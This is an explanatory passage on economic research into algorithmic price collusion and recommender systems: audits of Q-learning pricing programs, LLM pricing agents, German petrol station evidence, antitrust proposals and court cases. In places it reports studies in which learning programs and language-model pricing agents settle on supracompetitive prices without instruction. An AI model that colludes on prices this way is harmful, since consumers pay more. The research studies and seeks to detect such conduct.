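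They also forced programs to raise their prices. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded with a price cut, much as it did to undercutting. In about nine pairs out of ten, every possible starting point led back to the same long-run prices, so the return to those prices after a cut does not prove that the programs respond specially to cheating. De Moraes and De Losso matched trained programs with others they had not trained with and kept learning off. This lowered a price index, on which 0 is the Bertrand-Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, from 0.67 to 0.13.

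Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Textbook punishment strategies also respond to price rises, as Calvano and colleagues had pointed out in 2023, though they found it puzzling that programs would learn to do this by trial and error. The universal return to high prices was also not new, since the 2020 paper had reported it for 92% of sessions as a sign that cooperation restarts reliably. A good collusive strategy might well return to high prices in this way.

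The 17.5% average gain is much harder to explain, because it seems to contradict the finding that half the sessions ended in equilibrium. De Moraes and De Losso suggest that the 2020 check considered one changed price at a time, after which the program returned to its usual strategy. A program could pass that test and still gain from a longer plan. Their training procedure also differed from the original, so they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule. The average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The 2020 claim that the programs come close to optimal play now looks doubtful, but the findings of high prices and of losses from a simple price cut have held up. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026), a simulation study from the same month, already cites the audit as a reason for caution about such tests.

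### How prices lock in

In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) proved that high prices persist after experimentation ends if two conditions hold: the high price has the highest estimated value, and no other price has an estimated value above what the firm would earn by charging the high price forever. The estimates need not be right. If all the firms happen to choose the same high price throughout the experimental phase, they do not learn, then or later, that undercutting is profitable.

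This kind of lock-in is spurious by Calvano and colleagues' definition. The proof shows that it can happen but does not show that it is common. With two firms and 15 prices, the theorem's guaranteed minimum probability is at most 1 in 50,625, and the same reasoning shows that programs can also lock in the competitive price. Chica and colleagues also note that long exploration makes a difference. Once programs have tried undercutting many times, their estimates reflect what happened afterwards, including any punishment. In the main setting of the 2020 experiment, random exploration alone updated each cell about 20 times, so complete ignorance of price cuts is unlikely to explain those results. The programs may still have missed the longer plans that the audit found.

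### Faster programs and language models

Calvano and colleagues had expected more advanced algorithms to learn faster. Frick (2026) tested this in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* using soft actor-critic, a method that replaces the table with neural networks, so that each experience also changes the estimates for similar prices. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices, but the results were less reliable than those of Q-learning. The average profit gain was about 30%, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of tests, although the gain from cutting was usually tiny. Another modern method reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but it charged high prices whatever the rival did, so it lacked the punishment that would make the collusion genuine.

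The timing of price changes also matters. In the simulations of *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* (2026), neural-network programs that changed prices at the same moment, as in the 2020 model, ended up 69% of the way from the Bertrand-Nash price to the monopoly price. When each firm changed its price at its own random times, the figure was 36%. Each average comes from only five runs, but the difference is large, and real firms seldom change prices simultaneously.

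The learning time may matter less for language models, because they are already trained. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who claim to have run the first experiment on whether pricing agents built on language models collude without being told to. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as evidence of price fixing. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Lee and Park tested nine language models and reported prices above the Bertrand-Nash level in markets with two and three firms. As with Q-learning, such results may depend on how similar the competitors are. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the less patient agent has more to gain from cutting its price immediately.

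Prices in real markets also depend on how customers shop. Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao tracked nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. They found that heavy use of pricing algorithms was associated with lower prices in product categories where customers compared only a few offers.

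## What has Pastorello argued about competition policy and recommender systems?

Competition law mainly forbids agreements, so firms may be able to overcharge their customers lawfully if pricing programs can keep prices high without communicating. Pastorello and several co-authors have argued that authorities should respond by testing the programs. Pastorello, Calvano, Calzolari and Denicolò have since turned to recommender systems, software that predicts which products a user will like and shows those first. They found that these systems can also raise prices, even when no seller colludes.

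### Four policy papers, 2019 to 2021

The policy papers that Pastorello co-wrote differ in how firmly they call for change. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Denicolò, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the legal, economic and computer science literature and concluded that the traditional tools for fighting collusion may need rethinking if algorithms sustain it better than people do.

In a July 2020 article in the *CPI Antitrust Chronicle*, Calvano and colleagues called algorithmic collusion "a real risk" but found it "still difficult to tell" whether policy should change. They set aside several uses of pricing software that raise no new legal question. If managers agree on a price and use software to maintain it, or instruct their programs to play tit for tat, people are still making the decision. The new case is a program that is told only to maximise profit and learns to collude by itself.

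In the same article, the four economists reconsidered why most countries tolerate tacit collusion between people. Authorities believe it rarely succeeds, they could not detect it without accusing innocent firms, and they would have no remedy, since managers cannot forget how to collude. With pricing software, an authority could demand the program, test it in a simulated copy of the market, and order the firm to stop using it. Programs may also be better than people at colluding, as they are at chess and Go, although the economists admitted they had no clear evidence for this.

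Pastorello's firmest statement on competition policy appeared in *Science* in November 2020. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), written with Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that antitrust policy should look at pricing rules instead of communications. The idea builds on a 2018 article by Harrington. The *Science* article states that all five authors, including Pastorello, contributed equally, whereas the paper on the pricing experiment has no statement of contributions.

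Four months later, Pastorello and ten co-authors were more cautious. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), they said it was too early for concrete policy recommendations and advised regulators to move carefully while learning more. They warned that a ban on pricing algorithms could hurt consumers and would be almost impossible to enforce.

### The case for testing pricing rules

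The *Science* article divides collusion between people into three stages: managers communicate, adopt a pricing rule that combines a high price with a threat to punish anyone who undercuts it, and charge the high price. Courts concentrate on the communication because the other two stages make poor evidence. To judge whether a price is too high, a court would need to know the firms' costs and the demand for their products. The rule exists only in the managers' heads, and if the threat works, there is no punishment to observe. Even a visible price war might have an innocent cause, such as a fall in demand.

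Learning programs can arrive at such a rule without communicating, so they leave none of the evidence that courts rely on. But a program's rule is easier to examine than a manager's intentions. An investigator can present the program with any price cut and record its response, holding everything else constant. This test is modeled on the forced price cut in the 2020 pricing experiment.

Calvano and colleagues defended looking for low prices as a way to detect collusion. They argued that the price war in such a test is a threat that normally never has to be carried out, and that it ends with a return to the old high price. Under real competition, prices would stay low.

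They proposed three steps of research to make the idea practical:

1. Create collusion in the laboratory, in realistic simulated markets. Researchers know the competitive price there, so they can recognise collusion by its high prices.
2. Audit the programs to find out which features of their pricing rules keep prices high. Possible features are retaliation, price matching, and a stronger response to a rival's price cuts than to its price rises. Because programs may invent strategies that no economist has thought of, computer scientists might add a second module that explains the strategy in words.
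3. Constrain the learning process so that programs do not arrive at such rules, much as computer scientists try to prevent racial and gender bias.

Lawyers could then use the results to make certain pricing algorithms unlawful, perhaps under Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition. The authors saw a precedent in *U.S. v. Coscia*, a 2017 case that made certain programmed trading rules illegal in securities markets. Lawyers could also use the results to hold firms responsible for whatever pricing rules their programs learn, which would give firms a reason to monitor the programs.

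### Evidence from German petrol stations

For evidence from a real market, the policy papers mainly cite *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues. Pastorello was not one of its authors. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but nobody outside the industry knew which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

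Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, summarize it in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They list four signs that a station had adopted the software: changes in how often it changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to crude oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from headquarters, which should not depend on conditions at any one station.

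Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, these increases are about 1 and 3 cents. Margins did not rise for stations without local competitors, or in the small markets where only some stations had adopted. Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors too. Where all stations had adopted, they also became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The *Science* article lists this kind of asymmetry as a sign of collusion.

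The study gives good evidence that the software weakened competition. The evidence that the programs learned to collude independently is weaker, because the researchers could not see the programs or tell whether competing stations had bought the same one. A shared supplier could coordinate prices without any such learning. Clark and Ershov also said they knew of no direct evidence that any of the companies had behaved anticompetitively. The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues reported an average increase of 9%, and of 28% where both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software.

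### Objections

In *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law* (February 2020), Schrepel argued that algorithmic collusion was a popular subject because of publication bias. No competition authority had measured how common it was, and searching a legal database for the phrase returned no cases. Schrepel thought that even if it were common, it would be "old wine in new bottles". Authorities could use algorithms to detect it, and lawyers could assign liability to the firm that used the program or the company that wrote it.

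The petrol study partly answers the first complaint, though one market cannot show how common the problem is. The lack of court cases is weak evidence, because few people sue over conduct that the law allows. Schrepel's argument about liability has the same difficulty, since lawyers can only assign blame for a violation and tacit collusion is not a violation in most countries.

The objection that nobody has a workable test is harder to answer. Assad and colleagues noted that pricing algorithms have no standard format, that small design choices can change how they behave, and that the results may depend on the rivals they face, as they did in the 2020 experiment. An investigator who tests a program against the wrong opponent may therefore see competitive prices from a program that colludes in its own market. Testing all the competitors' programs together would help, but the investigator would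 need every firm's software as it was at the time.

A test for retaliation could also miss harmful programs, since Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can stay high without retaliation. If the test required a stronger reaction to price cuts than to price rises, it might even clear the programs that inspired the proposal, because De Moraes and De Losso found that those programs usually punish both. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in *Science* that it would be hard to put a test into practice, interpret opaque algorithms, and persuade courts to use such technical evidence. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of pricing software, such as faster responses to market conditions.

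### The law in 2025 and 2026

US federal courts have not adopted the proposal, and their recent decisions make it harder to apply. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, describes two cases. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competitors do not form an agreement just by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026. In *FTC v. Amazon*, a 2024 ruling allowed a claim about Amazon's "Project Nessie" pricing algorithm to proceed, but the court treated the algorithm as one company's own practice, which Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act covers only if there is evidence of anticompetitive intent. This requirement is a serious obstacle to using Section 5 as Pastorello and his co-authors suggested in *Science*, because they were worried about programs that collude without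 anyone intending it.

Courts have yet to settle how the law treats programs that learn to collude by themselves. Sethi proposes testing them much as the *Science* paper does, by running the algorithm in a controlled simulation to see whether it settles on a strategy of reward and punishment. Sethi believes that the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, already covers such programs, because a firm that adopts an avoidable collusive algorithm does more than watch its rivals' prices. Pastorello and his co-authors, by contrast, thought that the law would have to change.

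### Platforms as a remedy

Online marketplaces might be able to weaken collusion without a court case. The 2021 paper describes simulations by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, three of its eleven authors, in which a platform shows customers only the products with the lowest prices. In theory, this pushes competing sellers to cut their prices to cost, but a cartel would lower its prices only slightly. A more elaborate version gives a seller that cuts its price an advantage in later periods, so that it stays visible even if rivals undercut it a little and loses less when they punish it. In simulations with Q-learning programs, this version reduced prices substantially and benefited consumers under a wide range of conditions, even though they had fewer products to choose from.

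Rewards for price cuts can also backfire. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) shows that a stronger reward lowers prices when all products offer consumers equally good prospects. When prospects differ, consumers may lose valuable alternatives and become less selective, which can raise every seller's price.

### How recommendations can raise prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, favour the view that the main effect of recommender systems is "personalized prominence". The system leads each consumer to a different product first, so consumers make fewer comparisons but start with a product that suits them better. The alternative view is that recommender systems make search easier, so consumers compare more products and sellers have to compete harder, which lowers prices.

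In their model, which follows earlier work by the economist Asher Wolinsky, a consumer pays a cost s to inspect each product and stops on finding one that is good enough. The lowest acceptable value r is the one at which another inspection would bring an average gain just equal to its cost:

E[max(v − r, 0)] = s

Here v is the next product's value to the consumer minus its price. If v is spread evenly between €0 and €10 and an inspection costs €0.20, then r is €8.

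According to the summary of the University of Bologna's research project *Algorithms and economic choices*, recommendations then raise prices in three ways. The first is front-loading, which changes who visits a seller first. Suppose that hikers would pay €20 for a travel guide, other tourists would pay €12, and the seller has no costs or rivals. If ten visitors arrive at random, five of them hikers, the seller earns €120 by charging €12 and only €100 by charging €20. If a recommender system instead sends nine hikers and one other tourist, the seller still earns €120 by charging €12 but €180 by charging €20.

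The second mechanism is reliance. Consumers who trust the recommendation expect the other products to be worse. If they expect those products' values to range only from €0 to €9 in the example above, r falls from €8 to about €7.10. A consumer who has found a product worth €7.50 will now buy it instead of searching further, so its seller can charge more.

The third mechanism, price salience, matters when consumers see prices before they inspect products. Without recommendations, a seller that cuts its price moves up in consumers' search order. A recommender system also ranks products by how well they are likely to suit each user, so a price cut moves a product up less and the seller has less reason to cut prices.

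### The simulations

To measure these effects, the four economists built artificial markets and used them to train a collaborative filtering algorithm, a type of recommendation algorithm used in practice. The algorithm starts with a table of users' product ratings, most of which are missing. It estimates a few hidden traits for each user and product, uses them to predict the missing ratings, and recommends to each user the product with the highest predicted rating.

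In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025) modelled their simulated data on those from a well-known Netflix competition, with about 30 users per product and ratings for only 1.2% of possible user-product pairs. They ran 100 simulations for each setting and compared the results with markets in which consumers search at random without help.

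They first held prices fixed, as on a subscription service. Recommendations made consumers between 1.2% and 5.8% better off by improving matches and reducing search costs, but also turned mainstream products into superstars. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by summing squared market shares, at least doubled. A doubling is equivalent to going from four equal sellers to two. The algorithm's own errors caused most of the increase, and training it on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced made little difference.

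When sellers could set their own prices, prices rose by about 15% in markets where tastes differed most and by about 7% where consumers largely agreed on which products were better. Most of the benefit to consumers then disappeared, leaving a net effect that ranged from a loss of roughly 1% to a gain of roughly 4%. These simulations left out price salience, because the recommendations did not depend on prices and consumers did not see prices before inspecting products.

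The choice of comparison matters for these results because real shops without personal recommendations seldom leave customers to search at random. They can display popular products prominently. Calzolari and colleagues also cite two theoretical papers from 2022 in which giving consumers information before they search lowers prices. They attribute the different result to those papers' assumption that one person's tastes reveal nothing about another's, which would make a recommender system useless. This is a reasonable reply, but the price increases come from simulated consumers.

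The four economists also studied platforms that favour one seller. These platforms send the favoured seller some customers whom another product would suit better. The seller lowers its price to keep them, and its competitors cut theirs in response. Consumers still lose overall because of the poorer matches. The researchers concluded that this practice is more likely to be an abuse that excludes competitors than one that exploits customers through high prices.

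### Are consumers better off?

In the first version of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) concluded that recommender systems were likely to benefit consumers overall for reasonable parameter values, although giving the algorithms more data could reduce the benefit. The project summary, which covers work to February 2026, puts more weight on the harm, stating that prices rise systematically and that the increase can cancel out the gains from better matches and easier searches.

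The two conclusions are compatible, since one describes the likely result and the other a possible one. There is also no clear sign that the authors have changed their minds. In *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, the abstract of a June seminar talk, Calvano (2026) again expected consumers to gain.

Pastorello and his co-authors do not want to ban personalized recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. In a related paper, they tested a stricter rule requiring platforms to recommend the same products to everyone. Prices fell, but the recommended products suited consumers so much less well that consumers were worse off overall. They see more promise in limiting the data that the algorithms use, because beyond a certain point the harm from higher prices outweighed the benefit of better matches.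 The Act also gives regulators access to platforms' recommendation algorithms and training data, and an audit of pricing programs would need the same kind of access.

Bocconi University in Milan coordinated the Italian project, which ran from September 2023 to February 2026. Denicolò led the Bologna team, which received €67,473. In the 2024 article, Pastorello and Denicolò acknowledged different funding, from FAIR, an AI research programme that the European Commission funds. The project also planned to study AI bidders in online advertising auctions, but its summary includes results only for recommender systems. The recommender paper has circulated as a CEPR discussion paper, and the *Review of Economic Studies* has invited the authors to revise and resubmit it. When the University of Bologna summary was written, they were finishing the revision and planned to resubmit the paper within weeks.
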